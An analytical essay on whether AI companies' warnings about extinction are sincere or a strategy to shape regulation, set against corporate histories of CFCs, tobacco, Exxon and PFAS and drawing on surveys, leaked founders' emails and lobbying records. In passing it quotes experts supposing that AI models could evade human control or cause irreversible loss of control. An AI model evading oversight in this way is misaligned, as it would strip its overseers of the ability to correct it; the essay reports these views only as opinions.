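Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory. It promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it resisted most limits for the next decade. In September 1986 it began to support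 international limits, a year before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The simplest explanation is that the evidence had improved. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify stopping CFC production. On 15 March, a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop production. Its commercial position can hardly have changed in under three weeks, so the panel's report probably triggered the decision. But we can't tell whether the report persuaded DuPont's managers that CFCs were dangerous or only that stricter laws were coming.

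In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), the American negotiator Richard Benedick recounts that some Europeans suspected that American companies already had substitutes for CFCs and were using the ozone scare to sell them. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back that work around 1981, when regulation seemed less likely. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), finds that most of the progress on substitutes came after the Montreal Protocol, which counts against the suspicion.

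DuPont could have had a commercial motive even without a finished substitute. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that it expected to do better than its competitors in a market for new chemicals because its research was stronger. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless the law restricted CFCs. American producers also feared that, without international limits, Congress would restrict them but not their foreign competitors. These incentives explain why DuPont supported international limits in 1986 better than they explain why it gave up CFCs when it did in 1988. No lawsuit opened DuPont's files on CFCs as the tobacco cases opened Philip Morris's, so historians must infer much of its motive from timing and incentives.

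### The cigarette makers' doubts and Exxon's forecasts

In December 1953, the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The companies kept to this position for four decades. In 1994 the president of Philip Morris USA told Congress, "We don't know what causes cancer right now," and he and other executives denied that nicotine was addictive. Yet the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a competitor, had written in a confidential 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

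Internal papers from Brown & Williamson leaked in 1994, and litigation then made millions of pages from the whole industry public. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law. The appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, more than 55 years after the meeting at the Plaza, and found that the companies had known their statements were false when they made them. A planning document from 1989 also showed that tobacco companies in Britain knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. They promoted the codes anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with the government.

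Exxon's scientists began warning its managers about global warming in 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the company's forecasts with observed warming. They found 16 temperature projections in internal memos and journal articles from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academics. They counted a projection as accurate if its rate of warming was statistically indistinguishable from the observed rate. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some were high and low variants of the same forecast, and when each set of variants counts once, 10 of 12 forecasts (83%) were accurate. If the test also allows for errors in predicting how much carbon dioxide people would emit, 75% were accurate by either count.

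Forecasts with wide error bars pass this test more easily, so it also helps to compare average projections. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and those of academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. In public, the company expressed much less confidence. Its chief executive wrote in 2000 that the science was not good enough for "reasonable predictions", and his successor called climate models "not competent" in 2013. A 1988 memo had set out the public strategy of emphasizing uncertainty.

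Journalists published the internal documents in 2015, 38 years after the first warnings. Supran and colleagues took them from public archives, one of which ExxonMobil provides. Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the University of Miami's record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among the paper's funders. Readers may therefore discount the paper's account of the company's intentions, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

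The public didn't know that Exxon's management had received the same global warming forecasts that its executives were calling unreliable. The forecasts themselves were not exactly hidden, since academics had published similar ones and five of the twelve documents with projections were Exxon's own scientific papers.

### PFAS and DuPont's other chemical

DuPont and 3M, the main manufacturers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics, hid the hazard itself. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 documents from the two companies' files. By 1970, DuPont's laboratory had found that C8, the PFAS it used to make Teflon, was "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested." In 1979, the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a closely related compound, and both died within two days.

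The companies then surveyed pregnancies among their workers. Two of the eight pregnancies at DuPont produced babies with eye or facial defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to establish the cause, but 3M had seen eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from C8 and presented this as a precaution. In April 1981, it prepared a sheet of answers for employees stating that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at DuPont.

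The documents became public because a lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued DuPont in 1998 for polluting a client's land and obtained its files. Starting in 2011, some 40 years after the laboratory's warning, a scientific panel that DuPont had agreed to fund in a later settlement linked C8 to kidney and testicular cancer. Gaber and colleagues contrast the "production of silence" in this case with the tobacco industry's manufacture of doubt. The silence was incomplete, since 3M's medical director published a study in 1980 that reported the chemicals in workers' blood, though he found no ill effects.

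DuPont's punishment also illustrates the earlier calculation about when hiding pays. In 2005, the company settled Environmental Protection Agency claims that it had failed to report what it knew, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.2 million on environmental projects. Its revenue from C8 was about $1 billion a year. Suppose that honest reporting would have cost DuPont $100 million, and that exposure would have brought the same cost plus the settlement. Concealment would then have been cheaper unless the chance of exposure was above about 86%. Later, people who had fallen ill won $670.7 million, but DuPont might have owed some of that even if it had reported the danger promptly.

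In 1988, the year DuPont gave up CFCs, its laboratory wrote an internal summary of the dangers of C8, which the company did not publish. Calling DuPont either honest or dishonest would therefore be misleading. It faced different incentives for the two chemicals. Outside scientists had discovered the danger of CFCs, and any rule would cover all the producers, whereas hardly anyone outside DuPont and 3M knew about C8, and only those two companies would face lawsuits over it. Frontier AI developers face both sets of incentives.

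### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Comparing AI developers to tobacco and oil companies is difficult because those companies denied the danger, whereas several AI executives announce it. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, argues that the purpose is the same. Tobacco executives held off regulation by saying that the evidence of harm was too weak. In his version of the distraction theory, AI executives talk about the end of civilization to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and to make it seem that only they can control the technology.

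He relies mostly on the order of events. Official papers on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others signed a call for a pause on new language models, but none of the executives who signed it paused afterward. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

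We would also expect this sequence if the executives were sincere. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so people who were afraid of such systems had a reason to speak up that spring. The call for a pause is weak evidence that the leading developers were insincere, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year, so the criticism fits him better. Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents from any AI company.

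The AI Act also fits poorly with his argument. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept the rules against discrimination and other present harms from the Commission's 2021 draft, and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models if they pose "systemic risk". If the warnings were meant to spare developers from regulation, they at first had the opposite effect. Von der Leyen's later retreat fits his account better, but she may simply have worried that European companies would fall behind.

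AI developers resemble Philip Morris after 2000 more than they resemble the cigarette makers of 1953. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), Philip Morris was the first large tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive. It also asked for regulation. So a company can admit that its product is dangerous and ask for rules largely because it expects to benefit. But the admission told the public almost nothing new, since doctors had established the harm decades before. Anthropic and OpenAI warn about disasters that have not happened and that many experts consider unlikely, so their warnings can't be explained as a late concession to the evidence. However, these warnings are also much harder to check.

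The tobacco and oil companies knew of more danger than they admitted, so an alarmed private email about global warming was embarrassing for Exxon. If AI executives are using catastrophe as a distraction, we should expect them to be less worried about it in private than in public. An alarmed private email about losing control of AI would therefore support the claim that its author's public warnings are sincere, though it would still be damning if it described a failure that the company had hidden.

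### What internal files can settle

Philip Morris's stated support for sensible regulation was poor evidence of its motive, because the company would have said the same thing whether it had had a change of heart, wanted protection from lawsuits or hoped to freeze the market. Its internal files were much better evidence. They show that executives made protection from damages claims a condition of their support, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared mainly about public health. Most of the tobacco and PFAS files came out through litigation, and court exhibits have begun to give a similar view of some AI companies.

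Even a confidential memo may not reveal its author's real reasons. A lawyer at Philip Morris who thought regulation was right would still have had to persuade his superiors that it was good for business. Employees also know that a court may read what they write. Some of the DuPont and 3M papers record that executives wanted a memo destroyed, and a company that has learned from these cases may put less in writing.

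These cases are famous because the documents were damning, so they are a poor guide to how often companies deceive the public. Suppose ten out of 100 companies hide a serious hazard and lawsuits expose six of them. We would hear a great deal about those six, almost nothing about the 90 that had nothing to hide, and nothing about the four that were never caught. Someone who counted only the famous cases would conclude that every company lies. The evidence within each case is selected too. Bilott was looking for proof that DuPont knew about the danger, and the 39 documents that Gaber and colleagues read came from his collection. They show that DuPont misled its workers, but not how typical that was of the company, let alone of companies in general.

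## What developers said before they had a stake, and what they say in private

Frontier developers have released few of their internal files, but their leaders' early statements are easy to find. If Amodei, Altman and Musk warned about AI before they had AI companies, they can't have invented the warnings later to win favourable laws or to sell shares.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest recent version of this argument in October 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. He says it is "clearly false" that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be stupid. The second claim is the easiest to check, and it is only partly right.

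### The early statements

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, discussed strategy with four people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how a superintelligent AI could go wrong. Alexander dates Amodei's warnings about superintelligence from this meeting. But in the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei often takes the less worried side. Yudkowsky thought developers had to design an AI for safety from the start. Amodei replied that nobody understands how a perceptual system classifies things internally, and that he was "skeptical that an AI that employed those kinds of methods would necessarily be dangerous".

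MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements after all the participants had approved it. Yudkowsky had described an AI that is supposed to make people happy but instead fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found this class of failure implausible. He also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions.

Amodei did agree that an error in the way a system modifies itself could distort its later purposes, and he advised MIRI to explain in plain English why people should care about the problem. So he took the question seriously before he worked in AI, but his warnings today go well beyond the position he took at the meeting. He became more worried as he built a career in the industry, which could be because he learned more about the technology, because his interests influenced his beliefs, or both.

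Alexander quotes a July 2017 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in which Amodei's views were much closer to those he expresses now. Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, on a team that so far included only him and Paul Christiano. He feared that companies would race to develop the technology and neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give him, though it paid him a salary.

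Musk said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He called it "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight. He had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, although Alexander writes that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI risks. It lists budgets of about $1 million a year each for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few other groups in the field, so his gift could have funded both for five years. The gift was roughly a thousandth of his fortune, but it is hard to see how he could have hoped to profit from it.

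Altman's essay *Machine intelligence, part 1* appeared in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In the second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology and hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" among developers.

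Altman also had some stake in the field. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he had recently put money into a company doing AI safety research. In the interview Galef describes, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He also said that he might spend $100 billion on AI safety if he were President Obama.

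### Why early belief isn't enough

Altman's remark about great companies was probably a joke, but its two halves are consistent, because anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to fear it and to build it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 technology entrepreneurs expected this in 2014 and went on to found nearly all the frontier developers. Most founders would then have early warnings on record whether or not the danger was real. Those warnings would show that the founders hadn't made up their fears after starting their companies, but the founders' agreement would be weak evidence of the danger, because people who disagreed would have started other kinds of company.

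Some critics accept that the fear is sincere but still object to it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the industry now seems to believe it. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who warn about AI mean what they say, but objects that they consider only themselves and their friends fit to be in charge. Evidence that Amodei was already worried in 2017 doesn't answer these objections.

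People may also exaggerate a sincere belief when it is useful. The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, told Canadian legislators that the theory that AI risk concerns are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. But he added that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. We can't infer from what Musk believed in 2014 why he or anyone else chooses to say it in a particular week in 2026.

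Altman changed what he emphasized. A freelance journalist traced his statements up to the end of 2024 in the Obsolete Newsletter. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In September 2024 he published an essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction and specified only one drawback, disruption to jobs. Amodei also sounded more cheerful as Anthropic grew. In October 2024 he published about 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly because he had a reputation as a "doomer".

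The journalist thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators pushed both men towards optimism. One reader suggested instead that Altman talked up the danger while OpenAI needed money and supporters, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. The journalist replied with a guess that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. ChatGPT's behavior may also have reassured him. Whichever explanation is right, the change counts against the view that the warnings are advertising, because OpenAI had far more to sell in 2024 than in 2015, yet Altman said less about extinction. Fear of regulation would explain the change, and so would Altman having become less worried.

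The newsletter also found that, among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, said AI was no different from how microwaves work. If talk of extinction helped big technology companies in general, more of their leaders should have joined in. But Nvidia makes money from every developer that buys its chips and has no reason to want fewer developers, so Huang's attitude is weak evidence about whether a company that mainly sells models could profit from such talk.

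### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's first argument relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey by Portfolio, gives the median answer as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. In 2023, the answers to the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

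AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance. The question covers both extinction and a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its power, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still answer 10%.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2098, although the two questions seem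 nearly the same.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered, but if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would be about 34%, not 51%. Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, argued in its *FAQ*, written before the latest results came out, that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

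Self-selection can greatly skew estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to people who had come to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%. AI Impacts chose its sample much more carefully, and its respondents gave much lower estimates.

The respondents' employers matter when judging their motives. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, because these companies now publish less in the places from which it drew names. This makes the survey a poorer guide to what OpenAI's staff think, but a better test of whether people without shares in OpenAI have the same concern, and many clearly do. Academics have interests too, since fear of AI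 can bring them grants and attention, but few of them would gain much from a law that excluded Anthropic's competitors.

Other surveys asked different questions and got similar results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction. The experts also thought that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers, had the greatest responsibility for reducing the risks, a conclusion that AI companies would have little reason to promote. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a poll in which more than half of the AI researchers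 questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

Smaller polls show how wide the disagreement is. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

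Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, are two of the best-known researchers who worry about extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes both remarks, as well as Bengio telling Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

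Alexander describes both men as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which has been true of Hinton only since he resigned. But resigning to warn people is better evidence of belief than warning them while employed by an AI company. LeCun isn't worried, and his commercial interests favor playing down the risks.

Some sceptics have less at stake than LeCun. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. That objection applies to confident reassurance as much as to confident warnings. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, questions a specific step that the warnings often skip. He doubts that an AI could easily make a virus capable of killing everyone, and compares the task to building with Lego without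 instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole model. Both spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

This evidence is more useful for judging the warnings than for judging the companies. When Ng and LeCun attacked the extinction scenario in 2023, they considered it so baseless that only a commercial motive could explain the warnings. About half of the researchers who answered the survey would disagree, so a critic can no longer infer that Amodei is insincere merely because he takes the risk seriously. But a company that wanted to frighten lawmakers would do best to choose a danger that many independent experts also fear. When Philip Morris finally admitted that nicotine was addictive, the admission was true and also served the company's interests.

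### Emails, notes and private conversations

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded it for. The two sides have since published many of the founders' emails from before anyone expected a lawsuit. On 25 May 2015, three months after his essay, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a new project that would "aggressively support all regulation". His private view of the danger matched his public one, but the email also showed that he wanted to beat Google.

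A month later, Altman discussed a public letter calling for AI regulation. He thought they should start the new laboratory first and then release the letter, with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He had already called for regulation in his essay that spring, so the work could hardly have given him the idea. This is a strategic disclosure in the sense used here because he was choosing the letter's timing and presentation for their effect, even though he apparently believed what it would say. He was doing this before OpenAI had a product or had been formally founded.

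The emails show a clearer gap between what the founders said about openness in private and in public. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish. Within weeks, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building powerful AI. He worried that someone unscrupulous might use their work to build an unsafe system, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. On this point the founders were more worried in private than in public, and they let the public think the policy was more permanent than it was.

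In September 2017, when the founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Altman and Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. They asked Altman whether building human-level AI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They told Musk that he had shown he wanted absolute control, although he denied it. People who worked with Altman and Musk every week were unsure of their motives, so outsiders probably can't infer them from press statements.

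Brockman's words are the most openly commercial. In private notes from 2017 that also became public through the lawsuit, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, reports a similar episode from the same year. Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, proposed to executives that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, and eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

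Hedley has since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, so he may remember Brockman unkindly. His presentation is better evidence because he made it in 2017. It suggests that then, when Anthropic didn't exist and so had no lead, people close to Amodei privately wanted the coordination between developers that he asked for nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

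These documents are a biased selection, because Musk's lawyers looked for emails that embarrassed OpenAI and OpenAI published ones that embarrassed Musk. Most date from OpenAI's first few years, when it had nothing to sell, and they reveal little about what Altman thinks now. In September 2026 he told staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's development, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. This matched what he said publicly a few days later. But a chief executive addressing a large staff during a public row must expect his words to leak, so the match is weak evidence that he says the same in private.

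Private remarks can also reveal why someone plays a risk down. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to stop talking about the danger of AI, and brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers along. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter, he did this because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would "do the world harm" with AI. He may well have also found Musk's fears silly, since in 2016 he publicly called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. A critic who thinks that Amodei's interest in regulation discredits his warnings should apply the same standard to Zuckerberg's reassurance.

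Other reports of private conversations are second-hand. The newsletter's author asked an employee of one leading developer whether its founders took the extinction risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", replied that the concern was usually genuine. We don't know who the employee was or what they stood to gain by saying so.

Coxon gives a similar account under his own name. He wrote in September 2026 that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that he also accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down the power of what they are building. If he is right, executives are doing the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts, because those who exaggerated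 for publicity should sound calmer in private. But he didn't say which executives he meant, and an executive who tells anxious researchers that he shares their fears may be trying to keep them from leaving.

### Employees who spoke at a cost

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said that it would not take back vested shares from former employees, but he couldn't count on that when he refused, so his decision is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to speak. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. OpenAI's desire for such an agreement is only slight evidence against the theory that it profits from alarm, because many companies ask departing staff not to criticize them, and the clause would also have covered complaints about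 its managers.

Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned at 27, about ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving. In the statement quoted by International Business Times, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic understands them but is "locked in a race to get there first". He also accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which would be an odd message for the company to arrange as advertising.

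There is slightly more evidence for the suspicion that someone organized Coxon's publicity. Wilcox (2026), a columnist hostile to Anthropic, cites a report he doesn't name and writes that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day, and that it has also worked with people associated with MIRI. Even if Wilcox is right, Coxon might well have wanted professional help, because his post on X was attracting millions of readers. Wilcox offers no evidence that Anthropic hired the firm. MIRI's leaders want to stop the development of superintelligence, so a link to them would point to campaigners who want Anthropic's main business to end, rather than to Anthropic.

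Others followed Coxon. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google DeepMind, where his team was designing faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

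Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, and that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the series, notes that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and safety researchers are heavily over-represented. The interviews show that some well-informed employees are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate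 how many.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz writes that current employees are discouraged from discussing extinction, mostly by their company's culture but sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. If companies were promoting fear as marketing, he argues, they wouldn't silence their frightened staff. This is good evidence against a crude version of the advertising theory. It is weaker evidence against the idea that companies choose their warnings carefully, since an executive who wanted to decide when and how the public heard about a danger would also want employees to keep quiet. Anthropic doesn't completely control what its employees say, since Hubinger was still working there when he publicly agreed with Coxon.

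Axios reported in late November 2026 that some employees think models now in use inside their companies can't be released safely. This claim is harder to interpret than a resignation because it suggests both that the companies have lost confidence in their safeguards and that they have something far more powerful than anything on sale, which might please investors. Anthropic had listed its shares only days earlier. An employee who is truly alarmed has no obvious way to report a dangerous model without also making it sound impressive.

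## What developers asked lawmakers for, and whom the rules would burden

An executive can call for regulation without wanting any law that is likely to pass. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* pointed out in spring 2026 that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that Congress will probably ignore them, then later claim that they warned Washington. A company's position on a specific bill is better evidence of what it wants, because the bill's provisions would cost somebody money.

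### From licensing to the first state laws

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter treatment under the AI Act. The company had told officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself but could be used for high-risk purposes. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify all general-purpose models as high-risk, but it gave their developers separate duties.

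So Altman wanted a strict rule for future models and a lenient one for models that OpenAI was already selling. The distraction theory predicts this combination, but he may just have thought that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors would be dangerous.

In his own Senate testimony that July, Amodei (2023) asked for something similar to licensing, with safety tests that new models would have to pass before release. He said that Anthropic's position at the frontier allowed it to "see ahead and warn about risks". Anthropic was less keen on California's SB 1047, which would have made developers write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state act before any harm had occurred. It wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and most enforcement before a disaster.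 After they made many of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta said that it would discourage the release of open-weight models. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Few startups could have spent $100 million on training a model, so SB 1047 would have applied almost entirely to large developers. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it wanted to avoid regulation rather than burden small rivals. Anthropic's proposed amendments suggest the same motive, since they would have reduced its own exposure. However, Anthropic ended up closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta did.

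In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about the danger or the competence of regulators. But OpenAI had also become a much larger business since 2023, and by then a licensing system would have applied to its most important products.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It gives no one the power to stop a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a similar agreement with the federal government.

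New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter and would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Illinois later enacted SB 315. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

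The table compares what the leaders of five developers have said about AI risk with what the companies did about particular texts.

| Developer | Public statements | Texts it supported | Texts it opposed or tried to narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Altman warned of extinction in 2015 and asked for licensing in 2023 | The EU code of practice; the RAISE Act after its revision | High-risk status for its models in the EU; SB 1047; parts of SB 53 |
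| **Anthropic** | Amodei has warned Congress since 2023 | The EU code; SB 53; the RAISE Act | SB 1047 until legislators amended it; the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
| **Google DeepMind** | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction | The EU code | SB 1047 (through Google) |
| **Meta** | Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "hysterical" in 2016 | None of those listed here | SB 1047; the EU code |
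| **xAI** | Musk has warned of extinction since 2014 | SB 1047 (Musk personally); the safety chapter of the EU code | Colorado's AI Act |

Meta is the most consistent of the five, since it neither warned of extinction nor wanted laws against it. OpenAI has the widest gap between its warnings and its positions on bills. xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated decisions, so the lawsuit doesn't show whether Musk sincerely fears extinction or the company is using it as a distraction.

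### Companies paying for opposite results

Federal filings show that OpenAI and Anthropic rapidly increased their lobbying spending. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025. The filings list the bills a company discussed, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

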